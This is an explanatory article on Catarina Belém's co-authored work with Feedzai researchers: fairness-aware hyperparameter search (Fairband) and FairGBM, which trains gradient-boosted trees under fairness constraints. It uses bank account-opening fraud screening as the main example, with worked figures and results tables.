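# Catarina Belém's co-authored work on fair hyperparameter search and FairGBM

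## Background: Belém, Feedzai and fairness in bank fraud screening

Catarina Belém is a computer scientist who co-authored two papers on fairness in machine learning with researchers at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud-detection models for banks. Both papers are about screening online applications for bank accounts. A model that catches many fraudsters can also reject honest applicants in one age group much more often than those in another. Belém and the Feedzai researchers wanted to shrink that gap without letting much more fraud through. The first paper presents a method for searching among many candidate models for ones that are both fair and accurate. The second presents FairGBM, a program that trains gradient-boosted decision trees under fairness constraints. A gradient-boosted model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

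Belém studied information systems and computer engineering at Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and later worked under Pedro Saleiro as a research data scientist in Feedzai's responsible AI group. Belém then started a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, with support from a Fulbright grant that Técnico announced. Belém's research there covers fairness, explainability and uncertainty in language models, according to AIhub's *Catarina Belem*.

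André F. Cruz is the first author of both papers. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), which appeared at the data-mining conference ICDM, lists Cruz, Saleiro, Belém, Carlos Soares and Pedro Bizarro, in that order. *FairGBM* (2023), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists Cruz, Belém, João Bravo, Saleiro and Bizarro. The arXiv version of *FairGBM* and Feedzai Research's own *Publications* list add a sixth author, Sérgio Jesus. The conference's page does not list him, but the acknowledgements in the published text mention his feedback and his help in answering the reviewers. Neither paper states who did what, so Belém's own ideas and experiments cannot be identified from them, and the results belong to the authors jointly.

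### How the screening works

The account comes with a line of credit, which makes it attractive to fraudsters. They apply under a stolen or invented identity. Once the account is open, they use all the credit or receive illicit payments through the account, and the bank bears the loss.

The model scores each application, and the bank blocks every applicant whose score is above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also turns away more honest people. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate applicants who are wrongly blocked, and the bank in both papers allows at most 5% to avoid losing customers. Within that limit, the bank aims for the highest possible fraud recall, or true positive rate, which is the share of fraudulent applications it catches.

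In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 applications, 100 are fraudulent and 9,900 are legitimate. This 1% fraud rate is roughly that of Feedzai's data. The bank will tolerate at most 495 wrongful refusals. The table compares three ways of handling the applications, and the 65% recall in the last row is an illustrative assumption.

| Policy | Frauds caught (of 100) | Honest applicants blocked (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
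|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Block 5% at random | 5 | 495 | 94.1% |
| Use a model with 65% recall at the 5% limit | 65 | 495 | 94.7% |

The policy that catches nobody has the highest accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, so the authors instead measure recall at a fixed false positive rate. In the last row, the model blocks 560 people, and 495 of them, almost nine in ten, have done nothing wrong. Fraud is so rare that most of the people blocked are honest, even when the model is good and its error rate is modest.

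### What counts as fair

The fairness question is which groups those 495 people belong to. Predictive equality requires the false positive rate to be the same in every protected group, so that an honest applicant aged 60 runs the same risk of refusal as an honest applicant aged 30. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in every group, and equalized odds requires both.

The appropriate fairness definition depends on what a positive prediction does to the person who gets it. In fraud screening it leads to a refusal, so the authors class the task as punitive, and the person wronged is the honest applicant whom the model flags. Cruz and colleagues add in the 2021 paper that a bank account and its credit line matter for economic well-being and social mobility, and that the European Union treats holding an account as a basic right. In what they call an assistive task,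 a positive prediction brings help and the harm lies in being overlooked. They use equal opportunity for one such task, a dataset of school projects at risk of missing their funding target. On the fraud data, equal opportunity would give young and old fraudsters the same chance of getting caught, but it would not help honest customers.

Predictive equality compares only honest applicants, so it does not require the bank to refuse the same share of each age group. If fraud is more common among older applicants, a model can satisfy the definition and still block a larger share of them overall.

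To put a number on all this, the authors divide the lowest group rate by the highest:

$$\text{fairness score} = \frac{\min_{a} P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=0)}{\max_{a} P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=0)}$$

Here $A$ is the applicant's group, $Y=0$ means the application is legitimate, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model blocks it. Equal rates give 100%. If a model wrongly blocks 10% of honest older applicants and 3.5% of honest younger ones, it scores 3.5/10, or 35%.

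A model like that can still meet the bank's rule. Suppose that 2,200 of the 9,900 legitimate applicants are older and 7,700 are younger (an invented split). The model then wrongly refuses 220 older people and about 270 younger ones, and the total of about 490 is under the limit of 495. So the 5% rule by itself doesn't protect either group. At an equal rate of 5%, the bank would wrongly refuse 110 older applicants instead of 220, but 385 younger applicants instead of 270. Unless the model gets better at detecting fraud or the bank accepts more of it, equalizing the rates mostly moves wrongful refusals from one group to the other.

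Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't reflect how high the error rates are. A bank with error rates of 1% and 2% for the two groups scores 50%, and so does a bank with rates of 5% and 10%, although the second treats everybody worse. A fairness score also means little without the recall. Blocking 5% of applicants at random scores 100%, because random selection ignores age, but it misses 95 out of 100 frauds.

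### The Account Opening Fraud data

The main test in both papers uses the Account Opening Fraud (AOF) data, a private Feedzai dataset of more than 500,000 anonymized online applications. Cruz and colleagues describe the data most fully in the 2023 paper, where they identify the source as a large European consumer bank. Each application has 67 features: 42 numerical, 19 binary and 6 categorical. Most summarize the original information or its context, for example by counting the applications that arrived in the last hour.

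Each application is labeled fraudulent or legitimate a few months later, once the account owner's activity has shown which it is. This is a sensible way to label fraud, but it works only if the account was opened. Applicants whom the bank turned away presumably left no such evidence. If so, the measured false positive rates describe only applicants who had already passed some earlier check.

The share of applications that were fraudulent ranged from 0.85% to 1.5% over the eight months in the 2023 paper and was higher in the later months. Fraudsters adapt, and a model trained on year-old applications does poorly on recent ones, so the authors trained their models on the first six months, used the seventh to choose among them and kept the eighth for the final test. A random split would have mixed later applications into the training data and made every method look better than it would be at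 a real bank.

Age is the protected attribute in both papers, and the stated aim is to prevent ageism. In the 2023 paper, the authors add that they chose age because it makes the problem hard. They call the relation between the fraud rate and the applicant's reported age "surprising but clear". If fraud is more common at certain ages, then age and anything correlated with it help to predict fraud. A model that relies on these signals also raises the scores of honest people of those ages. For the 2023 experiments, the authors split applicants into those under 50 and those aged 50 or more.

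The 2021 paper describes six months of applications and the 2023 paper describes eight, although both report a total of over 500,000. The experiments therefore used different samples, so comparing scores between the papers cannot show which method is better.

### Fairness against recall

A fairer fraud model usually catches somewhat less fraud. For example, a bank might train three models: A, with a recall of 68% and a fairness score of 35%; B, with 62% and 70%; and C, with 60% and 50%. The bank has no reason to choose C, because B is better on both measures. A catches more fraud than B but is less fair, so the bank can't choose between them on these scores alone. A and B are on the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which any fairer alternative performs worse and any better-performing alternative is less fair.

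A bank's frontier depends on the models it has trained. If a new method produces a model D with a recall of 67% and a fairness score of 80%, B drops off the frontier. Much of the evidence in the two papers comes from comparisons of this kind, which test whether the method finds models that other methods miss with the same computing budget.

No algorithm can settle which point on the frontier to choose. A bank might be able to say how much it would pay for one fewer wrongful refusal in the disadvantaged group, which would determine how much of one goal to trade for the other. Where no such figure exists, Cruz and colleagues recommend showing all the models on the frontier to the people with a stake in the decision and letting them choose.

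### Before, during or after training

Many methods for reducing unfairness existed before either paper. In an interview that Feedzai published to promote the open-source release of FairGBM, Belém said that existing algorithms were slow and damaged performance so much that "companies had no confidence in deploying those models". The papers make the same criticisms in more detail and group the methods into three families by the stage at which each one acts.

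Preprocessing methods change the training data before the model is fitted. They may re-encode the features to remove their correlation with the protected attribute, or alter some of the labels. They work with any type of model, but because they act before training, they cannot guarantee that the resulting model will be fair.

In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unfairness or a constraint that the model must satisfy. Each method tends to work only with certain models and certain definitions of fairness. Google's constrained-optimization library works only with neural networks, as Cruz and colleagues note in the 2023 paper, but gradient-boosted trees hold the best results on many tasks with tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a bank's). Exponentiated gradient (EG), a method in Microsoft's fairlearn package that trains many models in turn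 and combines them, does work with boosted trees. However, it takes much longer and outputs only a yes or no instead of a score, so the bank can't set a threshold to hold the false positive rate at 5%.

Postprocessing leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. It is simple, works with any model that produces scores, and can equalize error rates exactly on the data used to set the thresholds. One of two objections Belém and her co-authors raise is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, which for ethnicity or religion would mean asking every customer. This is a serious obstacle in general, but a weaker one in the case they study, because the bank already has its applicants' ages.

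Their other objection is that it makes little sense to train a biased model and repair it afterwards (postprocessing). In 2021 they suggested that this was "inherently sub-optimal"; in 2023 they wrote more cautiously that it can be suboptimal, depending on the structure of the data. They cite theoretical work and other researchers' experiments in support. Neither paper tests postprocessing, so neither shows whether the objection holds on the fraud data.

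The 2021 paper proposes a way around all three sets of drawbacks that uses a step companies already take. Before Feedzai delivers a model to a client, it trains and compares hundreds of candidates with different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. The usual practice was to rank those candidates by performance alone.

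## 2020–2021: searching for models that are fair as well as accurate

Ranking candidate models by performance alone can do harm because models that perform equally well can differ widely in fairness. Cruz and colleagues trained about 10,000 models on each of four datasets, varying the hyperparameters each time, and found a wide spread of fairness scores at any given level of performance. On Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, one model was 44.8% fairer than the best performer and only 0.8% worse at the task. A company that measures only performance would pick the best performer and not learn that a much fairer model performed almost as well.

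Belém and her co-authors therefore propose measuring fairness as well as performance during the search and using both to rank the models. The models learn exactly as before. Measuring fairness adds almost no computation, because it uses the same validation predictions as the performance measure.

### Earlier searches for fair models

Other researchers had already used hyperparameter search to make software fairer. *Software Engineering for Fairness* (Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues, 2019) describes itself as the first work to do so. They tuned four settings of a logistic regression and four of a decision tree on three small public datasets, with mixed results. On Adult, tuning the logistic regression cut the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.49 to 0.05, but recall fell from 0.42 to 0.04, which the paper calls "minor damage". The gap nearly closed because the tuned model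 identified very few of the positive cases among either men or women. Tuning the decision tree on Adult did not change its results.

The Feedzai authors do not cite that study, but they do cite Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020). *Fair Bayesian Optimization* had also reported that equally accurate models can differ greatly in fairness. In one of its examples, which predicts reoffending, the unfairness of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fell from 0.13 to 0.04 as its accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The method requires the user to set a limit on unfairness in advance. To choose which configuration to train next, it estimates each untried configuration's likely improvement over the best fair model so far and multiplies that by the estimated probability of staying within the limit.

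Perrone and colleagues argue that a fixed limit suits cases where the law sets one, because the search then wastes no time on models the law would forbid. Cruz and colleagues object that the chosen limit may be unattainable, and that the user never sees how a slightly looser or tighter one would have changed the results. The objection matters for the fraud data, where they report only one limit, the bank's 5% cap on false positives.

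The same five authors had posted a first version of their own method, Fairband, in October 2020. Fairband is a fairness-aware search that quickly discards weak candidates, and the fraud data was one of its four test cases. By 2021 they had added two other search methods, FairRS and FairTPE, made the bank the main test case and run new experiments.

### Combining two goals in one score

To rank models on two measures at once, the authors add them up using a trade-off weight α between 0 and 1:

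$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{performance} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{fairness}$$

Only performance counts at α = 1, and only fairness at α = 0. The test averages from the fraud experiments illustrate the effect of this weight. Models selected by Hyperband, an ordinary search method, had an average recall of 68.4% and an average fairness score of 35.2%, while those selected by FB-auto, a version of Fairband, had 64.0% and 74.2%. The table treats each method's averages as a single model.

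| α | Hyperband's score | FB-auto's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| 0.90 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| 0.95 | 66.7 | 64.5 |

The two tie just below α = 0.90, where one point of recall counts as much as about nine points of fairness. There is no natural standard for weighing recall against fairness, because recall is a share of frauds caught and fairness is a ratio of error rates.

A weighted sum can also exclude useful models. Suppose the search finds a third model with a recall of 66% and a fairness score of 50%. It belongs on the Pareto frontier because neither of the others beats it on both measures, and a bank unwilling to give up four points of recall might well want it. Yet it never ranks first, because FB-auto's model scores higher whenever α is below about 0.92, and Hyperband's does whenever α is above about 0.86.

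On a plot of recall against fairness, this third model lies inside the straight line joining the other two. Wei and Niethammer (2020) explain in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a frontier, those that bulge outward, and that most methods that penalize unfairness during training share this limitation. They recommend Chebyshev scalarization instead, which weights a model's shortfall from the best attainable value on each measure and ranks the model by the larger weighted shortfall. If a point of recall counts ten times as much as a point of fairness, that shortfall is about 24 for the third model, 39 for Hyperband's and 44 for FB-auto's, so the third model ranks first.

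Cruz and colleagues knew about the problem, but they argue that the frontier in this kind of task is "most often *convex*", as their own plots suggest, so a weighted sum should miss little. They add that a weighted sum converges faster than the alternatives. Methods that rank one model above another only if it is better on both measures can leave too many models unranked.

This defence depends on the shape of the observed frontiers, and Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) found the opposite shape on Adult in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*. They used neural networks and a different fairness measure, the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to have high incomes. The frontier curved inward, and search rules based on the whole frontier covered it better than rules that combine the goals into one score. They did not test Fairband itself. When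 they looked only for the most accurate model with a gap of at most 0.1, all six search methods, including random search, had error rates between 16.4% and 16.7%. The choice of formula seems to matter more to a bank that wants to see all its options than to one that wants a single good model.

### How Fairband searches

Hyperband saves computing time by stopping the training of poor candidates early. Fairband works the same way but ranks candidates by the weighted score, so at α = 1 it is identical to Hyperband. It first draws 81 random configurations and trains each on about 1.2% of the training data. It then trains the best 27 on three times as much data, and keeps cutting the candidates to a third and tripling the data until it trains the last one on all of it. Each of these five rounds takes about as much computation as training one model on the full data.

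A configuration that looks poor on a tiny sample might have done well on the full data. In the fraud data, 1.2% of the training set is at most about 6,000 applications, perhaps 60 of them fraudulent. Fairband therefore repeats the process with fewer candidates and a larger starting sample. The table shows how many models it trains on each share of the data.

| Starting candidates | On 1.2% | On 3.7% | On 11% | On 33% | On 100% |
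|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 34 | – | 34 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | – | – | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | – | – | – | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 5 |

A complete run tries 143 configurations. For the same cost, random search could train about 24 models on the full data.

The search assumes that a model with a better mix of fairness and performance on little data will usually keep its lead on more data. Belém and her co-authors checked this indirectly by measuring the share of surviving models on the Pareto frontier after each round. That share rose steadily as the search discarded candidates, as it should if the early rankings are informative.

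### Choosing the weight automatically

Somebody still has to choose α. FB-auto does so by a rule, which it applies again in every round:

$$\alpha = 0.5 \times (\text{mean fairness} - \text{mean performance}) + 0.5$$

FB-auto gives more weight to whichever measure has the lower average in a round. If the models average 60% on fairness and 40% on recall, α is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.5, or 0.6, and recall counts for more in deciding which models survive. Models trained on small samples tend to perform poorly, so the authors expected performance to get more weight in the early rounds and fairness to gain weight later. For the final choice, FB-auto calculates α from the averages over all the configurations it has sampled.

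The rule is convenient, but α depends on which models are in the pool, not on the harm done by a missed fraud or a wrongful refusal. If the company added a batch of fair but useless candidates, α would rise even though nobody's priorities had changed. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) also uses a weighted sum, but sets the weights by optimizing a fairness measure that the user specifies, which at least ties them to a stated goal.

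FairRS and FairTPE use a fixed α of 0.5. Like ordinary random search, FairRS draws configurations at random and trains each on the full data, but it selects the one with the highest weighted score. FairTPE adapts the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE). TPE compares the hyperparameter values common among good results in earlier trials with those common among the rest, then proposes new configurations that resemble the good ones. In FairTPE, good results are those with high weighted scores. FB-auto's shifting weight would not suit TPE, which needs a stable definition of a good result.

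### Results on the fraud data

The search covered LightGBM's boosted trees, random forests, single decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks. It also varied the share of fraud in the training data, leaving out enough legitimate applications to bring it to 5%, 10% or 20%. The researchers ran each method 15 times, with a budget of 2,400 units per run, where one unit covers training on 1% of the data. They chose models and decision thresholds on validation data, then measured them on separate test data. The table gives the test averages.

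| Method | Fraud recall (%) | Fairness score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 68.4 | 35.2 |
| Random search | 68.1 | 45.0 |
| TPE | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| FB-auto | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 52.6 | 81.3 |
| FairRS | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| FairTPE | 59.2 | 80.0 |

Cruz and colleagues report that FB-auto achieved 111% higher fairness than Hyperband for 6% lower recall, and that FairTPE achieved 137% higher fairness than TPE for 14% lower recall. These changes are relative. In absolute terms, FB-auto gained 39 percentage points of fairness and lost 4.4 of recall, so the bank would miss about 4 more frauds in every 100. Hyperband's models already missed about 32 in 100, so the number of missed frauds would rise by roughly 14%, which a bank concerned about losses would probably consider before the 6% drop in recall.

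Belém and her co-authors estimate that the models FB-auto selected would approve 411 more older legitimate applicants a month than those Hyperband selected. They don't say how many younger applicants would lose out, though at the same 5% limit a similar number of other people must be wrongly refused instead.

Much of the gain in fairness does not require a more sophisticated search. FairRS draws its candidates exactly as ordinary random search does, but choosing among them with fairness in mind raised the fairness score from 45.0% to 68.6%. Its loss of recall on the test data was not statistically significant. FB-auto did somewhat better than FairRS on both fairness and recall. Comparing it with FairRS, rather than with ordinary random search, gives a better estimate of what its search adds.

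Fairband with α fixed at 0.5 gave up almost 16 points of recall. Even with equal weights, its test averages give a score of about 67, against 69 for FB-auto, possibly because equal weighting lets fair but weak models through the early rounds, when few candidates have had enough data to catch much fraud. FairTPE scored slightly higher than FB-auto at equal weights and found some of the best individual models, but its results varied more from run to run.

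### Results on three public datasets

Belém and her co-authors repeated the experiments on three public datasets, measuring performance by precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. For Adult, they imagined a welfare programme to find people on low incomes, and asked for equal true positive rates for men and women. For COMPAS, which contains criminal records, the task was to predict who would reoffend, and fairness meant equal false positive rates across races. For Donors Choose, the school-funding data, the model flagged 1,000 projects and was meant to have equal true positive rates across schools' poverty levels.

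| Dataset | Hyperband: precision / fairness on test data (%) | FB-auto: precision / fairness on test data (%) | FB-auto: fairness on validation data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.0 / 54.1 | 91.6 / 90.9 | 94.7 |
| COMPAS | 73.6 / 51.2 | 70.1 / 90.0 | 95.8 |
| Donors Choose | 53.6 / 35.0 | 50.7 / 86.5 | 98.2 |

As on the fraud data, fairness improved greatly while precision fell by roughly three to seven points. Fairband's search method also helped more here. On COMPAS, FairRS and FairTPE reached fairness scores of only about 68% and 70% on the test data, and their precision was lower than FB-auto's too.

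On all three datasets, however, FB-auto's models were less fair on the test data than on the validation data. Some decline is expected, because a search through many models tends to pick models whose validation scores were partly due to luck. The problem is worse when the dataset is small, since a few people can then change a group's error rate. In the 2020 experiments, the authors set the overall false positive rate on COMPAS at 2%, and FB-auto's fairness score fell from 97.0% in validation to 41.6% in testing. They blamed the strict limit and the size of the dataset, which has only 7,214 records. In 2021 they set the limit at 10%, and the drop shrank to about six points. On the much larger fraud data, the fairness score rose from 68.1% in validation to 74.2% in testing.

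### Adding a method that trains for fairness

Fairness-aware search can also include models trained with other fairness methods. Cruz and colleagues added exponentiated gradient (EG), the in-processing method from Microsoft's fairlearn package. On the fraud data, EG produced one model on the Pareto frontier, with a fairness score above 80% but a recall of only 40% to 50%. All other models on the frontier were LightGBM, and FB-auto selected LightGBM in all 15 runs. On Adult, EG reached combinations of fairness and precision that no other model had reached, but FB-auto still selected other model types more often.

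The authors conclude that a company relying only on bias-reduction methods may end up with much worse trade-offs. The experiment gives limited support for this, because they applied EG only to single decision trees. On the fraud data, they therefore compared EG on a weaker type of model with the strongest type trained without a fairness method. EG might have done better with boosted trees.

### The press release

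Feedzai (2021) announced Fairband on March 17, 2021 as a patent-pending product that customers would get in the second quarter of that year. In the press release, the company said Fairband would increase fairness by "up to 93%, on average", with no additional training cost and a "near-zero sacrifice" in accuracy.

The 93% matches the October 2020 results, in which FB-auto's fairness gains over Hyperband averaged 92.9% across the four datasets, so it is an average and not an upper limit. A gain of 152% on Donors Choose raised the average considerably. The gains were 76% on Adult, 73% on COMPAS and 71% on the bank's fraud data, the case closest to what Feedzai's customers do.

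The claim about training resources is justified, since Fairband and Hyperband had the same budget. "Near-zero sacrifice" is harder to defend, because performance fell by an average of 7.3% in those experiments. On the fraud data, recall fell by 9.3%, from 69.0% to 62.6%.

FB-auto's fairness gain over Hyperband on the fraud data grew from 71% in 2020 to 111% in 2021 because Hyperband's own score fell from 43.9% to 35.2%. FB-auto's score was almost the same in both rounds of experiments, 74.9% in 2020 and 74.2% in 2021.

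## 2022–2023: FairGBM trains boosted trees under fairness constraints

FairGBM builds the fairness requirement into training. When Feedzai announced it, the company contrasted it with Fairband, which tunes hyperparameters in the hope of finding a fair model. Such a search can select the fairest candidate but can't make any candidate fairer. According to Feedzai's *News*, the company released FairGBM as open source, for non-commercial use only, on September 16, 2022, and ICLR accepted the paper in March 2023.

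The 2021 experiments had already pointed to LightGBM as the type of model to work on, but the existing tools for training under constraints were poorly suited to it. Google's library can't train boosted trees. Exponentiated gradient (EG) can, but it outputs only yes or no, trains each of its models from scratch, and keeps them all (50 by default) in memory to make predictions.

Other researchers had tried to make boosting fairer by adding a penalty for unfairness to XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, or by training boosted trees against an adversary that tries to guess each person's group. Cruz and colleagues cite this work but did not test either method, so their results don't show whether constraints work better than penalties or adversaries.

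### Boosting as a game between trees and multipliers

A boosted model starts by giving every application the same score, here called $f$. A score of 0 means a 50% probability of fraud, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. In each round, the program calculates a gradient for every application, which measures how fast the model's loss would grow if that score went up. The gradient is the predicted probability of fraud for an honest applicant, and that probability minus 1 for a fraudster. The program then fits a small tree to the negatives of the gradients and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores. This pushes the score strongly down for an honest applicant with a predicted probability of 0.7, and strongly up for a fraudster at 0.2.

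The tree needs nothing from the loss except these gradients, so the authors can add a fairness term to the loss and leave the rest of LightGBM's machinery alone. For every group $b$, they require that its false positive rate be no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ below the highest group's rate:

$$\max_a \text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b \le \epsilon$$

Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_b$, a penalty weight that starts at zero. With the tolerance set to zero for simplicity, training works on the sum

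$$L(f) + \sum_b \lambda_b\left(\max_a \text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b\right)$$

where $L(f)$ is the ordinary loss. The authors treat this as a game with two players. One adds trees to make the sum smaller, and the other raises the multipliers to make it larger. While one group's rate stays too far above another's, the penalty keeps growing, until closing the gap reduces the sum more than a slightly better fit to the data would. Once the gap is within the tolerance, the multiplier shrinks again, though never below zero.

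The software's default tolerance is one percentage point, according to the documentation by Cruz and colleagues. That is quite loose for a bank with low error rates. Groups with error rates of 5.5% and 4.5% satisfy the constraint, but their fairness score is only 82%, because the constraint limits the difference between the rates while the score is their ratio.

### A smooth substitute for a false positive

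An error rate is hard to put into the sum because it has no useful gradient. If an honest applicant's score rises from −2 to −1, the false positive rate stays the same, because the applicant is still below the threshold of 0. When the score crosses 0, the rate jumps by one person's share. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the program can't use it to determine which way to adjust the score.

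Cruz and colleagues therefore replace each false positive with a smooth quantity:

$$\tilde{\ell}(f) = \log(1 + e^{f}) \quad \text{for legitimate applications, and } 0 \text{ for frauds}$$

It is about 0.05 at a score of −3, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at 2, so it grows steadily as an honest applicant gets closer to refusal. The authors also shift the curve slightly so that it equals 1 at the threshold. It is then never lower than the true count, which is 0 for an applicant the model accepts and 1 for one it blocks.

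FairGBM uses the substitute only to train the trees. The multipliers grow in proportion to the measured gap, which requires no gradient, so FairGBM updates them with the real false positive rates. This approach comes from the research behind Google's library. Its advantage is that the strength of the fairness penalty depends on how many honest people the model actually blocks.

### One round of training

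Suppose the model, partway through training, wrongly blocks 10% of honest older applicants and 4% of honest younger ones. The gap is 0.06. At a multiplier learning rate of 0.1, the software's default, the multiplier rises by 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.006, that round. If the gap stayed that wide for the first 50 rounds, the multiplier would reach 0.3.

Only the younger group's rate is below the maximum, so only its multiplier has grown, and the sum for the next tree has a single fairness term:

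$$L(f) + \lambda\left(\tilde{L}_{\text{older}} - \tilde{L}_{\text{younger}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{L}$ is the average of the substitute over a group. The slope of $\log(1+e^f)$ is $e^f/(1+e^f)$, which is always positive, so the fairness term increases the gradient for every honest older applicant and decreases it for every honest younger one. Trees move scores against the gradient, so the term lowers scores in the group with too many wrongful refusals and raises them in the other.

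Apart from the small shift, that slope equals the predicted probability of fraud, which is also the slope of the ordinary loss for an honest applicant. For this definition of fairness, the constraint therefore works much like reweighting the honest cases. With two groups of equal size and a multiplier of 0.3, each honest older applicant has a weight of about 1.6 and each honest younger applicant about 0.4. If the multiplier exceeds 0.5, the weight on honest younger applicants becomes negative, and training pushes the model towards refusing them.

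The fairness term excludes fraudulent applications, but a tree splits applications by their features, and some older fraudsters have the same features as honest older customers. When training lowers the honest customers' scores, it lowers these fraudsters' scores too, which is one way the method can lose recall.

With more than two groups, the same derivation gives the worst-off group the sum of all the other groups' multipliers. The formula printed in the paper multiplies that sum by $m-1$, where $m$ is the number of groups. This factor does not follow from the constraints, because each constraint enters the total only once. The factor equals 1 for two groups, so it does not affect the comparison of applicants under 50 with those aged 50 or more. With three groups, it would double the fairness term for the worst-off group.

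The formula also identifies the worst-off group by its average substitute instead of its true false positive rate, and the two measures can rank groups differently. If most honest younger applicants score just below the threshold while most honest older ones score far below it, the younger group can have the higher average even though the model blocks fewer of its members. With two groups, the fairness term then disappears from the next tree's gradients, although the real gap remains and the multiplier keeps rising.

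FairGBM needs each person's group only during training. The finished model scores new applicants without it, which avoids one of the objections that Belém and her co-authors raised to postprocessing.

### Keeping to the 5% limit

A bank normally trains its model and then moves the threshold until it blocks 5% of honest applicants. Moving the threshold can undo FairGBM's fairness, because training equalizes the groups' rates at one threshold, a fraud probability of 50%. Cruz and colleagues warn that the rates will probably differ at other thresholds, and that nobody knows before training which threshold will produce a 5% rate.

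They solve this by adding the bank's rule, an overall false positive rate of at most 0.05, as another constraint with its own multiplier. Training then adjusts the scores to fit a fixed threshold.

However, this constraint is only an upper limit, so it has no effect unless the model blocks more than 5% of honest applicants, in which case it lowers scores. When only 1% of applications are fraudulent, an ordinary model rarely puts anyone's fraud probability above 50%. Unless frauds get extra weight in training, the model may therefore finish well under the limit. The bank would then have to lower the threshold to reach 5%, and the groups' rates could differ again.

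### What the guarantee covers

The two players may never settle on a single model, so the convergence result behind FairGBM applies to a randomized classifier. For each application, this classifier draws a number at random, say 83, and scores the application with only the first 83 trees. Averaged over these draws, it nearly satisfies the constraints and nearly reaches the lowest loss possible under them. This takes little extra storage with boosting because the final model already contains all the earlier ones, whereas EG has to store separate models.

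A bank would struggle to defend such a system, since it could accept an application on one draw and refuse the same application on the next. The usual choice is to score everyone with all the trees, but the authors state that this final model lacks the same theoretical guarantee. In their tests, the two versions gave similar results on the fraud data and on census data, which is good practical evidence but not a proof.

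FairGBM departs from the theory in other ways. It uses a simpler rule for updating the multipliers than the original research did, which has a weaker guarantee. The theory also assumes that the substitute for each constraint is never smaller than the constraint itself. FairGBM's substitute is an upper bound on each group's error rate, but the constraint is a difference between two rates, and subtracting one upper bound from another does not always give an upper bound on the difference. Finally, the constraints apply to the training data, so a model can meet them there and still treat new applicants unequally.

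In the interview with Feedzai, Belém said that FairGBM "guarantees the resulting machine learning model will make less biased predictions". This claim is stronger than the theory supports, at least for the model a bank would use. Cruz went further in the same interview, saying that the model "cannot discriminate" by gender, race or any other sensitive attribute. FairGBM only equalizes selected error rates between groups that the user specifies.

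### Belém on why they built it

The interview is undated but probably appeared in autumn 2022, because Feedzai lists it above a post about an industry ranking that Feedzai (2022) announced on September 27. Belém told Feedzai that the project began with the realization that hardly anyone was using fairness methods in practice, especially in industry. She said that a system might decide whether she gets a mortgage or whether the listener gets a loan, and that nothing guarantees it won't discriminate against certain groups.

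Belém said the existing methods were slow, reduced performance too much, and came in "buggy frameworks". She called FairGBM "blazing fast" because it builds on LightGBM, and said it can handle several groups. She described the project as long and complex, and found it rewarding to see the tool reach production and have a real-world effect. She did not say where it was running or what had changed for applicants.

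### Results on census data

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on the fraud data and on five public tasks built from US census surveys. The main public task, ACSIncome, is a modern replacement for the Adult dataset, with about 1.6 million records from 2018. The model predicts whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and fairness here means equal true positive rates for men and women. During the conference's peer review, the team added the other four tasks, which concern employment, moving house, commuting time and public health insurance.

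They compared FairGBM with ordinary LightGBM, EG and two simpler relatives of EG that try fixed multipliers and return a single model. All the methods used LightGBM's trees. FairGBM and LightGBM each got 100 random hyperparameter configurations. EG got ten runs of ten models each, instead of its default of 50 models per run. This made the number of trained models equal but gave EG only ten chances to find good hyperparameters.

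For each method, the authors then selected the model with the best weighted sum of performance and fairness on validation data. They set the trade-off weight α to 0.75, so performance counted three times as much as fairness. The table shows the test results on ACSIncome and the total training time.

| Method | Fairness score (%) | Accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 99.3 | 81.7 | 9.9 |
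| LightGBM | 74.6 | 81.1 | 4.6 |
| EG | 93.8 | 81.6 | 99.4 |

FairGBM and EG are almost equally accurate. FairGBM is 5.5 points fairer, but EG was already fairly close to equal rates, so FairGBM's clearest advantage is that it trains in a tenth of the time. It still takes about twice as long as LightGBM, which matters little for most companies but does qualify the claim that FairGBM is "blazing fast".

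The constrained model beat the unconstrained one on accuracy because the selection rule passed over more accurate LightGBM models in favour of a fairer one. The preprint also includes results for models selected at α = 0.95, where LightGBM's accuracy was 82.0% and FairGBM's was 81.8%, so the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Results on the fraud data

The table gives the test results on the Account Opening Fraud data, with recall measured at the bank's 5% limit as before.

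| Trade-off weight | Method | Fairness score (%) | Fraud recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.75 | FairGBM | 87.5 | 65.9 |
| α = 0.75 | LightGBM | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| α = 0.95 | FairGBM | 80.2 | 66.6 |
| α = 0.95 | LightGBM | 36.0 | 67.3 |

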